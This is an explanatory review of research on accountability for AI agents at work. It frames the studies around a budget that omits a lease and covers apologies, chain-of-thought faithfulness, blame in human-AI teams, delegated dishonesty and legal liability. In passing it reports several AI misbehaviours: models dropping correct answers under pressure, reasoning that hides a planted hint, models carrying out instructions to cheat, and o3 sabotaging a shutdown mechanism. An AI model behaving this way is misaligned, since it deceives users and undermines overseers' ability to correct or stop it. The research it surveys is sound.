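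The models were often right to keep their claim. Answers were challenged whether or not they were correct, and about 96% of the initial answers to factual questions were correct. In most of those cases, the apology was misplaced. A manager who reads "I apologise for the oversight" may conclude that the agent has corrected a figure when it hasn't, or that there was an oversight when there was none. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%.

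*Beyond Bullshit*, a philosophical paper, argues that chatbots merely echo what people say when they apologise, and are probably not the kind of moral or linguistic agents that can apologise. That may be true, but a chatbot's apology would still be useful to the manager if better behaviour reliably followed it.

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) used the prisoner's dilemma to test whether a model's apology predicts that it will cooperate. They told two copies of the same model how the previous round had supposedly ended and let each decide whether to apologise. Each copy then saw the other's message and chose its next move. After betraying its partner, Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated 73% of the time if it had apologised and 41% if it hadn't, so its apologies were of some use in predicting its next move. Mistral Large 3 sometimes showed the opposite pattern.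 After both sides had defected, it cooperated 49% of the time if it had apologised and 94% if it hadn't.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologised after betraying their partner and then nearly always cooperated. The models chose when to apologise, so these results don't show that apologising caused the next move. But they suggest that the manager would have to learn how well an apology predicts cooperation separately for each model, and perhaps again after each update.

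People tend to find an apology more sincere when the apologizer makes a sacrifice. In a second experiment, an agent could apologize and also take on some of its partner's penalty points. After a betrayal, mutual cooperation followed such apologies from GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but not those from Claude and Mistral. The sacrifice was nominal, because the points did not affect later payoffs. A vendor that refunded its fee for the faulty budget would bear a real cost.

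### Whether the stated reason was the cause

The analyst's explanation helps the manager find other missing costs only if it identifies what went wrong. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. They have studied faithfulness mostly in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested the faithfulness of models' chains of thought with planted hints, a method that *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes and extends. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If the model switched to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful accounts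 tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a detailed explanation was not evidence of faithfulness.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters are available to download. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and, according to the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor of it.

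The kind of hint mattered too. Models acknowledged the hint 79% of the time when it was a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it was a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. A budget agent working from its own draft from last year might similarly copy an old omission and then give a different reason for it.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A different classifier raised his overall figure from 70% to 83%. Some switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint. *From Plausible to Actionable (2026)*, a position paper, points out that a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question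 again. This objection is most serious for the hints about earlier answers, because models switched to the hinted answer in only about 11% of those runs.

Users often see the final answer but not the working. A rougher count by keywords found that models acknowledged the hint in their working about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possible explanation is that the models were instructed to select one answer, so many replies may have contained little else. In either case, a manager who read only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgements.

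*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful (2025)* reports that unfaithful reasoning also occurs on ordinary test questions without planted hints, though less often in models that reason at length. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies each with a different argument.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness (2026)* is more encouraging. It measures whether a model's explanation helps other models predict what that model will do. Explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is close to what the manager needs, since she wants to know which other budget lines the same fault affects and doesn't need a full account of the computation. The findings are compatible with Young's, because an explanation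 can omit one cause and still improve predictions. But even for the best models, about two thirds of the wrong predictions remained, so it would be unwise to rely on an explanation alone.

The manager can't easily look up how faithful her own agent is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability (2026)* finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results, but they measure and report faithfulness differently.

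### How people react to a machine's mistakes

People can also lose more confidence after an error than the evidence justifies. In the first of five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people used application data to predict how well business students had done. Before the main task, some saw how a statistical model's forecasts for 15 students had turned out, while others saw the results of their own forecasts, of both, or of neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

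The statistical model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five studies. Yet people who had seen it make forecasts, including wrong ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecasts. Similarly, the manager might abandon the agent over the lease and go back to an analyst who misses more leases. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion (2020)*, reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts slightly.

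Losing confidence is different from being angry. In *Why human mistakes hurt more*, Qin, Zhou and Zhong report an experiment with 250 people in which human errors provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors, whether the error was minor or serious. So the manager might stop using the agent even though its error barely upset her, and keep the analyst despite being furious with him. If that is typical, an apology from the agent addresses resentment she barely feels and does not resolve her doubts about the next budget.

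### Apology, denial, explanation and promise

Much of the research on repairing trust after a machine's error involves robots. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery (2025)* gives some typical wordings for a robot that has made a wrong delivery. The robot might explain that it mixed up the room numbers, apologise and promise that it won't happen again, or deny the mistake and blame the room information it received. Although the denial sounds worst, it is easier to check than the promise because someone can look up what information the robot received.

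*WSM-Aware HRI (2026)* summarises several earlier experiments. An apology in which the robot takes the blame can restore more trust than a denial, and a denial sometimes does worse than no repair. Apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as errors accumulate. Trust also falls more sharply when the robot breaks a promise than after simpler repairs.

Other results are less consistent. *When Robots Say No (2025)* cites a review that found mixed results for all four strategies, and a navigation experiment in which blaming external factors repaired trust best. It also cites an experiment with repeated errors in which no strategy restored trust to its original level, perhaps because the next error came too soon.

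The source of the apology may also matter. *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust* describes an investment game in which 193 people received advice from a human-like or machine-like AI agent. The agent blamed its bad advice either on itself or on outside causes. Ufeoshi and colleagues report that how the apology was presented and where the agent placed the blame both affected how well the apology worked.

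*Who's Sorry Now (2025)* compares apologies from language-model chatbots. Its 162 participants generally preferred apologies that explained the error over rote or empathic ones, but they disagreed about which kind suits a hallucination, in which a model invents something. The study measured preferences and had no group without an apology, so it can't show whether any of these apologies was better than none. The explanation that people seem to prefer in an apology may also be false.

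The 37 participants in the online study *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* rated agents that accepted blame and apologised sincerely as more intelligent than agents that blamed others. The sample is small, but the result is a little worrying because an agent doesn't need to be especially intelligent to apologise.

### Restored trust and justified trust

Higher trust helps a team only if the agent deserves it. As before, checking a line costs the manager 1 unit and a missed error costs 5. The table gives her total cost for 100 budget lines about leases.

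| | She checks every line | She accepts every line |
|---|---|---|
| Agent unchanged, 70 lines right | 100 | 150 |
| Agent repaired, 90 lines right | 100 | 50 |

After the landlord's letter, she checks everything. A persuasive apology could get her to stop, whether or not anyone has repaired the agent. If the agent hasn't been repaired, the apology improves her opinion of it but costs the firm 50. If someone has connected the agent to the contract register and its accuracy has risen to 90%, her continued distrust costs 50, and she needs evidence of the repair.

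A trust rating can't distinguish these cases. To do that, experiments would have to measure how often people accept correct and incorrect answers after a repair, and few of the experiments above seem to. Even measures of behaviour can mislead. *When Robots Say No* mentions a simulated emergency in which researchers counted how many people followed a robot out of a building after it had violated their trust. Unless the robot has improved, a higher count may only mean that more people are following an unreliable robot.

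### Making the lesson last

An agent without memory between sessions cannot be relied on to keep its promise to include lease renewals from now on unless someone records the lesson where the agent will see it next session, such as in its instructions or in a file it always reads.

The manager can test the agent's explanation by trying to repeat the mistake, which she can't do with the analyst, who now knows about the lease. Suppose the agent says it missed the lease because the landlord's invoices weren't in the ledger. She can run the budget ten times with the invoices added and ten times without them. If the lease appears in nine budgets with the invoices and in none without them, the explanation was probably right. If it appears in only two of the budgets with the invoices, the explanation was at best incomplete. She needs several runs because the output can vary by chance. She can test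 whether a new instruction works in the same way.

### Agents that give and demand accounts

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) proposes that software agents should themselves take part in accountability by giving accounts of their own work, demanding accounts from other agents and using the exchange to improve. The paper is a viewpoint and reports no experiments.

In their scheme, people can ask the agent to account for a poor result. The agent reports what it did, answers follow-up questions and receives a judgement, which can lead to a sanction, a correction, compensation or a change of procedure. To prepare for questions, the agent keeps a "trace" of each task: the relevant facts at each decision, the options it considered, its choice and reasons, and the result. A person could rarely read a complete trace, so the agent has to select and summarise.

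They illustrate the idea with a hypothetical earthquake. A supply robot makes way for a rescue robot, takes another route and meets an obstacle that isn't on its map. The delivery arrives hours late, and injured people get worse. When the human operator asks why it didn't request a new map, the robot cites a rule that allows this only if the current map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator shortens the limit to one hour and postpones the drones' maintenance so they can map more often. A few days later several drones stop working, and the operator's supervisor finds that the operator never consulted a maintenance technician.

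The story makes a good case for asking questions before assigning blame, and it recognises that people must give accounts too. But the robots in it follow explicit rules, so anyone can check the rule and the age of the map. A budget agent built on a language model might cite a rule that had no influence on its draft. How far the manager can check its account depends on what it claims:

- "I searched the ledger but not the contract register." A log kept by other software can confirm or refute this.
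- "I would have included the lease if the invoices had been in the ledger." She can test this by running the budget again.
- "I considered the register irrelevant." This is much harder to check, because the reasons in the trace are also text that the model generated.

Cranefield and Oren list "account soundness" (whether an account correctly explains what happened) among the problems for future research. The proposal depends on this problem more than on most of the others. If the supply robot's account had been wrong, the operator would have changed the mapping rules needlessly and still lost the drones. Until the problem is solved, firms would do well to have separate software record events and to treat the reasons an agent gives as hypotheses to test.

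Having agents question each other doesn't remove the problem. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, each copy saw the other's stated reason for apologising. When one copy of Mistral had betrayed the other and said it was apologising to repair trust, both copies still defected about half the time. Cranefield and Oren also suggest that rational agents should escape some drawbacks of human accountability, such as attention to irrelevant factors. Current language models don't fit that description well, because they apologise much more often when the same criticism is worded more strongly.

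The paper warns that accountability can overload an organisation with procedures, because each inquiry tends to add another rule. A budget agent's instructions could easily grow in this way, with one line for the lease, another for the insurance and so on. With an agent, however, the manager can remove a rule, rerun the old budgets and delete the rule permanently if the results don't get worse.

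## Who is blamed when a mixed team fails

When the board's finance committee hears about the missing warehouse lease, its members will want to know whose fault it was. The agent drafted the budget and the manager signed it, and it is equally reasonable to predict that either one will get most of the blame.

Many people distrust AI, which makes the agent easy to blame. The manager also has a motive to blame it, because people tend to take credit for success and attribute failure to others or to circumstances. Psychologists call this the self-serving bias. Nobody can see exactly why the agent left the lease out, so her excuse would be hard to refute. On the other hand, the committee may think of the agent as office equipment and blame the manager, since checking the draft was her job and she is the one they can question and punish.

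### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over what the system did. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

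One of her cases is a crash on 18 March 2018, when Uber's self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. According to a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, the software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber's system had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time.

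That report came out two months after the crash. By then, websites and television channels had repeatedly shown footage of Vasquez glancing down before the impact. The local police chief had told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, and had not ruled out charges against the driver. DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reports that prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020 and that the NTSB named a failure on her part as the main cause. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and received three years of supervised probation, according to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

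The outcome fits the metaphor well, but it is less clear that the blame was misplaced. Vasquez was accused of being distracted by her phone, which she denied to investigators. If the accusations were true, she neglected the one task she had. Elish questions whether anyone should have had that task, because people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works and then taking over within seconds. Google found this "handoff problem" so hard that it stopped designing cars that relied on a handoff. Vasquez may have neglected her job, and Uber may also have created a job that people predictably neglect. Deciding how much of the blame was unfair requires a separate judgement of how much control each party had, which the metaphor doesn't provide.

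Formal rules can push blame towards the operator regardless of whom people would blame. US aviation law makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, even when the autopilot is flying it. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it leaves the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Elish points out that when poor coordination between the pilot and such an autopilot causes an accident, only the pilot can officially have failed. The budget manager is in a similar position if the firm's procedures treat her signature as proof that she checked every line.

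Elish also describes a case in which the machine got the blame. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The display showed that no dose had been delivered, so technicians could learn of an overdose only from patients who felt pain. By the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. She concludes that operators are most at risk of blame immediately after a highly publicised accident, and that what they could have known and done at the time also matters.

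These conditions are plausible, but she chose the accidents to illustrate her idea, so they can't show how often operators get the blame. Her evidence also comes largely from news coverage and official reports, and colleagues may assign blame differently.

### Four experiments about a bank

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, put this question to 1,801 English speakers from an online research panel. Each participant read about a two-member team that processes loan applications. One member was always human, and the other was either a second employee or an AI system. An internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake, but the story did not say which member caused it.

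Participants divided responsibility using sliders from 0 (the partner was responsible) to 100 (the human was responsible). In some versions they imagined being the human, while in others they judged somebody else.

| Study and number of participants | Mistake | Human being judged | Responsibility with a human partner | Responsibility with an AI partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302) | Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 40.8 | 47.8 | +7 |
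| 2 (602) | Falsified client finances | Another person | 51.4 | 64.6 | +13 |
| 2 | Wrong file numbers | Another person | 53.8 | 65.0 | +11 |
| 3 (296) | Loans too large to repay | Oneself | 48.5 | 58.9 | +10 |
| 4 (601) | Discriminatory lending | Another person | 55.1 | 64.1 | +9 |
| 4 | Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 45.3 | 55.6 | +10 |

(The paper's overview table implies 14 points for the falsified finances. The figure of 13 comes from the means in its text, which fit the reported average for that study.)

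In all six comparisons, participants assigned more responsibility to the human when the partner was an AI. The seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference. In the fourth study, participants assigned themselves about nine points less responsibility than they assigned a stranger called Jo. An AI partner raised both figures by about the same amount, so despite this self-serving bias, participants still held themselves more responsible when their partner was an AI. These results fit the experiment described earlier, in which human errors provoked more anger than AI errors.

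The effect is less dramatic than it may sound, because the slider takes a point from the partner for every point it gives the human. One could equally say that people hold an AI system less responsible than they would a colleague, as we would expect if they doubt that software can be responsible for anything. Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split as the correct answer when nobody knows who erred. That seems right for two employees, but a participant who thinks only people can bear responsibility has good reason to give the human all 100 points.

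Participants also disagreed more about responsibility when the partner was an AI. In the first study, the standard deviation of the ratings was 33 points with an AI partner and 24 with a human one. Random ratings between 0 and 100 would have a standard deviation of about 29, so many participants with an AI partner must have put nearly all the responsibility on one side. In the second study, ratings for the falsified finances were about twice as spread out with an AI partner as with a human one. Some people apparently do blame the machine, while others blame the person who works with it.

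Participants could not blame the bank's management or the vendor. The studies are therefore limited evidence for the moral crumple zone, since Elish's main worry is that operators take blame that belongs to designers and managers. The experiments support the narrower claim that a person gets more of the blame when working with an AI system than with a colleague.

### Why an AI partner might increase the blame

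Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is perceived autonomy. They suggest that people see an AI system as working within instructions and limits that others have set, so only the human seems to have been able to question or overrule a decision.

The second study tested this by asking participants how freely each team member could act. On another 100-point scale, participants rated the human's relative autonomy 17.6 points higher when the partner was an AI system. Each additional point of autonomy was associated with about 0.30 more points of responsibility. Multiplying the two gives a mediated effect (the part explained by autonomy) of 5.3 points, a little under half of the total effect of 12.2. The remaining 6.8 points have some other explanation.

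Two other explanations had less support. People might accept blame because working with AI threatens their sense of worth and taking responsibility restores it. But in the third study, having an AI partner did not significantly increase this sense of threat, and people who felt more threatened took less responsibility. In the fourth study, participants rated how much of a mind their partner had, including whether it could tell right from wrong, and gave the AI system about 3.6 out of 7 and a human partner between 4.6 and 5.0. These ratings did not predict how participants divided responsibility, so mind perception did not mediate the effect.

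The evidence that autonomy matters more than mind is weaker than it looks. Participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, and may have adjusted their ratings to justify their verdict. They also gave both answers on sliders that compared the two team members, but rated the partner's mind on a seven-point scale. Answers in the same format often correlate partly because of the format. No single study measured both autonomy and mind. A better test would vary how much authority the AI system has, as Nyilasy and colleagues propose. They suggest that the effect might reverse if the AI had broad authority or the human had to follow a strict procedure.

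The studies were not preregistered, but the same result in four separate samples makes a statistical accident unlikely. A bigger problem is that the mistakes were imaginary. Someone who accepts 56% of the responsibility for a fictional bank's lending loses nothing, while the finance manager might lose her bonus. All four studies also concern loans, and they measured what people said about responsibility, not whether they would report an error or accept a penalty.

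### The apparent conflict with the study of AI employees

The experiment by Wiles and colleagues seems to have found the reverse, since managers in firms with AI agents on their organisation charts held themselves less accountable when an AI employee had written the draft.

But that result compares an AI employee with an AI tool, while the bank studies compare an AI partner with a human one. The draft paper does not report a separate test of the matching comparison, between an AI employee and a human employee, within each kind of firm, though readers can estimate it roughly from the published figures.

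| Comparison | Approximate change in the share that the human takes or receives |
|---|---|
| Bank studies: AI partner instead of human partner | +7 to +13 points |
| All managers: AI employee instead of human employee | +1.7 to +1.9 |
| Firms without agents on charts: same comparison | +3.8 to +6.6 |
| Firms with agents on charts: same comparison | −6.0 to −15.5 |

The managers' results are given as ranges because the draft's graphs and regression tables differ. For firms with agents on charts, the graph uses an estimate of the human label's effect in that small subgroup alone, which gives −15.5. The table assumes the human label had the same effect in all firms, which gives −6.0. Both figures are negative, but the size is very uncertain.

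For managers as a whole, the difference of nearly two points is too small to distinguish from zero. The way they divided the rest of the accountability changed more. When Alex the human drafted the documents, managers assigned about 34 points to their team, which presumably included him, and essentially none to an AI system. When ALEX-3 drafted them, managers assigned about 19 points to the team and 17 to the AI system. So ALEX-3 received roughly the share the team lost, and the manager's own share hardly changed.

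The different working relationships could explain this. The bank employee and the AI system were partners, whereas Alex and ALEX-3 reported to the manager. A manager answers for a subordinate's work, so her share of the accountability may not depend much on whether the subordinate is a person or an AI. The questions also differed. Bank participants heard that the team had made a harmful mistake, while the managers had just reviewed real documents and said whom they held accountable for them. The managers could also name their team or the firm's leadership.

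Perceived autonomy could explain the negative figures in firms that list agents on their org charts. ALEX-3 had a job and had been on the team for six months, so managers used to such agents may have seen it as acting on its own. If so, the theory behind the bank studies predicts that they would shift some of the blame to it. However, Wiles and colleagues did not measure perceived autonomy, and calling ALEX-3 an employee did not make managers significantly more willing to let it decide things alone. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, but this explanation of how they fit together is a guess.

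### Delegation and dishonesty

People may also think about blame before anything has gone wrong. A manager who wants her budget to show a surplus could ask the analyst to leave out the lease, but she would have to say so explicitly, and he might refuse. She could instead tell the agent to find a surplus, without asking how it did so.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied a simple version of this choice. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could make money by reporting higher numbers. Some of the 597 people in the first study reported the rolls themselves, and others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program. The share who were completely honest depended heavily on how they gave their instructions:

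- About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves.
- About 75% were honest when they had to write a rule stating which number to report for each roll.
- About 50% were honest when they chose one of three sets of example data to train the program.
- About 15% were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

A second study with 801 people let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did so, and their rates of honesty were very similar.

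The 15% honesty figure is hard to interpret because only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest. Someone turning the dial at random would land there about 14% of the time, and a participant who moved it one notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. The main result held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the size of the reported rolls instead, and when they changed the labels on the dial. So vague instructions probably do encourage cheating, but this doesn't show that 85% of people set out to cheat.

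The effect of delegating to AI also depends on what it is compared with. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI agent. They described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked the AI to cheat more. In a fourth study, participants had to report earnings subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They told AI agents to declare 82.9% of the income on average, slightly less than the 85.0% for human agents.

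Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions, although they earned more by complying. The language models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. The difference held when the researchers gave each kind of agent the instructions written for the other, so the wording did not explain it. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all now old, so these rates may not apply to current systems. Warnings reduced compliance, but the one that worked best across the models was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's message, which a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add.

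The firm therefore loses a safeguard when it hands an analyst's work to an agent that always complies, because the analyst might have refused. The manager can also see from his reluctance that she has asked for something wrong. A good process for selecting agents may not replace this safeguard. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, people who could choose agents by their past reports preferred dishonest ones, whether human or machine, and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

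Köbis and colleagues suggest that vague instructions make cheating morally easier, because people can cheat without seeing themselves, or being seen by others, as dishonest. The results fit this explanation, but participants' answers to questions about their moral emotions showed no clear pattern. Participants in the die task had at most 60 cents at stake and did not have to defend their instructions to a superior afterwards.

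### Less effort beside a machine

A person who shares a task with a machine may also try less hard. Elish cites aviation research that found pilots' awareness generally declines as automation increases, and that they lose skills they no longer practise. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review covering several professions, describes how people become complacent when their role shrinks to clicking through approvals. It also describes "moral outsourcing", in which people under stress leave ethical and legal responsibility to a system that seems objective. Its model of how these problems cause one another is conceptual and still needs testing.

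Experiments on office work give mixed evidence on whether people work less when they have help from AI. In the medical experiment on hedges described earlier, people who saw a system's answers mostly stopped doing their own searches, which may have been laziness or a reasonable attempt to save time. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, the AI employee label weakened checking only in firms with agents on their organization charts. Among managers as a whole, the share who submitted no review was about 12% with the tool label and did not differ significantly with the employee label. Everyone in that experiment received a finished draft, so it can't show whether people work less with an AI draft than they would alone.

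An experiment meant to show that people slack because a machine shares the blame would have to distinguish slacking from sensible reliance on an accurate system. It could keep the system's accuracy constant and vary only whether participants alone answer for the result. The bank studies give some reason to expect the opposite, since people who feel more responsible beside an AI partner might check more, but the full-sample results from the managers show no sign of this.

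### What moves the blame

The finance committee is most likely to blame the manager if its members think the agent merely carried out her instructions, if she had the final say over the budget, and if a quick look at last year's figures would have revealed the omission. The bank studies support the first condition, though only through ratings participants gave after their verdict. The accident cases support the other two. Timing probably matters too, because a committee that meets in the week of the landlord's letter will know who signed the budget but may not yet know that someone in IT had never given the agent access to the contract register.

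Blame will probably shift away from her if she had no practical way to notice the omission, as with the Therac-25's technicians, or if an inquiry traces the fault before people have made up their minds. It may also shift if the firm has presented the agent as an employee with its own job. The evidence for this last effect comes from one subgroup in one experiment, in which managers judged their own accountability. An outside committee might judge them less leniently.

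An instruction as vague as "Find a surplus" may let the manager feel that she never asked for anything improper, but the committee could decide that choosing such a goal was itself the offence. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A saved prompt would be harder to explain away than an unrecorded conversation.

The firm may not benefit if the manager accepts all the blame. Nyilasy and colleagues see an advantage in people feeling responsible for what they do with AI, but warn of scapegoating, burnout and distorted learning from failures. If she tells the committee the lease was entirely her fault, its members may never ask why the agent couldn't see the contract register, and the building insurance could be missing from next year's budget.

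## Sanctions and legal liability

The finance committee can cut the manager's bonus, and the manager can dismiss the analyst who left out the lease. If the analyst had faked figures to get the bank's loan, a prosecutor could charge him with fraud. Such penalties have much of their effect before anything goes wrong. An analyst who worries about his probation review is more likely to call the property department than to guess, and colleagues who know this can rely on his work without checking all of it.

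A penalty has other effects once someone imposes it. Dismissal stops a careless analyst from working on the budget, and a reprimand may teach him what to check. Damages compensate the bank. Colleagues who gave up a weekend to repair the budget may feel that justice has been done.

### Penalties for software

Some of these effects carry over to the agent. The firm can withdraw the agent's access or correct it by changing its instructions, and a vendor can take every copy of a faulty version out of use. These measures work even if the agent doesn't mind them. But the agent can't compensate the bank because it owns nothing, and the bank can't sue it because it has no legal standing. It is less clear whether punishing the agent would satisfy anyone. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that punishing machines could meet a human need for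 justice after a harm.

Deterrence is the hardest effect of a penalty to reproduce with an AI agent. It requires someone who expects the penalty, wants to avoid it and can act differently as a result. The session that produced the budget ended months before the landlord wrote, so a penalty in March can't change what it did. A developer could train an agent to behave as if it feared a fine, but the training would then be changing its behavior rather than the fine, and the developer could have trained it to check leases directly.

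If an agent acts to avoid shutdown, a threat might also lead it to hide its errors instead of making fewer, as a frightened analyst might. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes tests by the research group Palisade in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model is now old, and it resisted less when the prompt referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself".

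### The responsibility gap

If nobody can usefully punish the agent, the obvious alternative is to hold a person responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that this will sometimes be unfair to everyone available. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can know well enough how it will behave and can control it.
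2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. If a car works as specified, the driver answers for the crash, and if the brakes were badly fitted, the manufacturer does.
3. A machine that learns acts on rules that nobody wrote and that nobody can fully predict.
4. So for some of its actions, neither the maker nor the user meets the condition.
5. The machine can't be responsible either.

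It follows that some harms have no responsible party. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines or accept the gap. AI agents make the third premise more plausible than it was in 2004. A user who asks an agent to plan an event approves one sentence, and the agent then makes hundreds of choices she never sees.

John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), identified a related problem that compensation does not solve. When someone causes serious harm, people look for a culprit who deserves to suffer for it, and they will still do so as robots cause more of the harm. But a robot can't deserve punishment, and a manufacturer or owner who took proper care doesn't deserve it either. Danaher worried that people would then punish someone anyway. Elish's crumple zone describes how that might happen to an operator. However, in the experiment by Qin, Zhou and Zhong described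 earlier, people were less angry about an AI system's errors than about a person's, so the wish to punish may be weaker than Danaher feared, at least for mistakes in an office.

The usual reply to Matthias is to reject his first premise, because people are already held responsible for many things they can't predict in detail. An employer pays when a delivery driver carelessly hits a parked car, even though she couldn't have predicted that particular accident. She chose to send drivers out, she profits from their work, and she can do more than the car's owner to reduce the risk. Similarly, the finance manager's firm could predict that the agent would miss something, though not that it would miss the warehouse lease, and the firm used the agent anyway because it was cheaper than another analyst.

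Several legal scholars argue that using an AI system should not free people from blame for the harm it causes. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) quotes Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, who found it hard to justify making someone practically immune from blame because she used a robot. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes a way to organise evidence so that a court can trace harm through the system to the people whose choices it carried out.

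The reply is convincing about who should pay but less so about blame, since a firm that tested its agent thoroughly and checked its drafts might fairly owe the bank money without deserving condemnation. It also depends on there being a firm. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, nobody who chose to run it is left.

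### Tying every action to a person

People and companies can be made to bear the consequences of an AI system's actions only if they can be identified. Arbel and colleagues call the problem of connecting each action to a human principal "thin identity". They compare it to the rules that require banks to check who their customers are.

In one example, a man lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI comes to his door because his house has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent listed in the logs. It could belong to a criminal, a careless company or the man himself, and a court can't consider whether its operator was negligent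 until it knows who the operator was. Everyone involved also has a reason to make their agents hard to trace.

The credentials and registries described earlier could solve much of this problem, but Arbel and colleagues argue that they would not be enough. A principal may be abroad, bankrupt or dead. Even a solvent principal within reach may have had no practical way to prevent the harm, because checking each of an agent's decisions would cost more than the agent saves. They compare a legal system that could punish only principals to one that could punish Walmart, but not the employee, for an employee's killing spree. Walmart usually can't know about such plans, whereas the employee does know and can easily prevent the crime by not committing it.

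The comparison is a good argument for punishing employees, but it applies to AI agents only if they also respond to the prospect of a penalty.

### Giving an agent something to lose

Arbel and colleagues think that capable AI agents will respond to sanctions, though they do not claim that AI systems feel fear. They argue that a system pursuing a goal adjusts to costs and obstacles, so it should also adjust to a fine that would leave it with less money or computing power for that goal.

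A penalty must reach the right agent, which requires the agent to have a "thick identity", meaning that the law can pick it out as a distinct, lasting unit with a coherent set of goals. Identical twins, Anna and Betty, illustrate the difficulty. Suppose Anna gets the blame whichever of them does wrong. If Betty cares nothing for her sister, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins are content as long as either one gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to everything while Betty carries on. The law has to treat them as two people in the first case and as one in the second. Whether two copies of a model count as one agent or two also depends on what each is trying to achieve, so nobody can settle it just by looking at them.

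Their solution is a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans own and AI systems run. It would work like this:

1. A human registers the company and discloses that she owns it. The company can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued.
2. She gives an AI manager a secret digital key. The manager can issue narrower permissions to other agents, for instance to spend up to $100.
3. A bank or supplier checks the permission against a public registry before it deals with the agent.
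4. The law treats anything done with a valid permission as the company's act. The company can't plead that a junior agent exceeded its instructions.
5. If the company causes harm, a court takes money from it, and its agents have less to work with.

A company's managers would have good reason to share control only with agents whose goals match their own. Companies whose managers chose badly would waste their money and run out of computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to behave like single agents, so courts would not have to decide how many AI systems each one contains.

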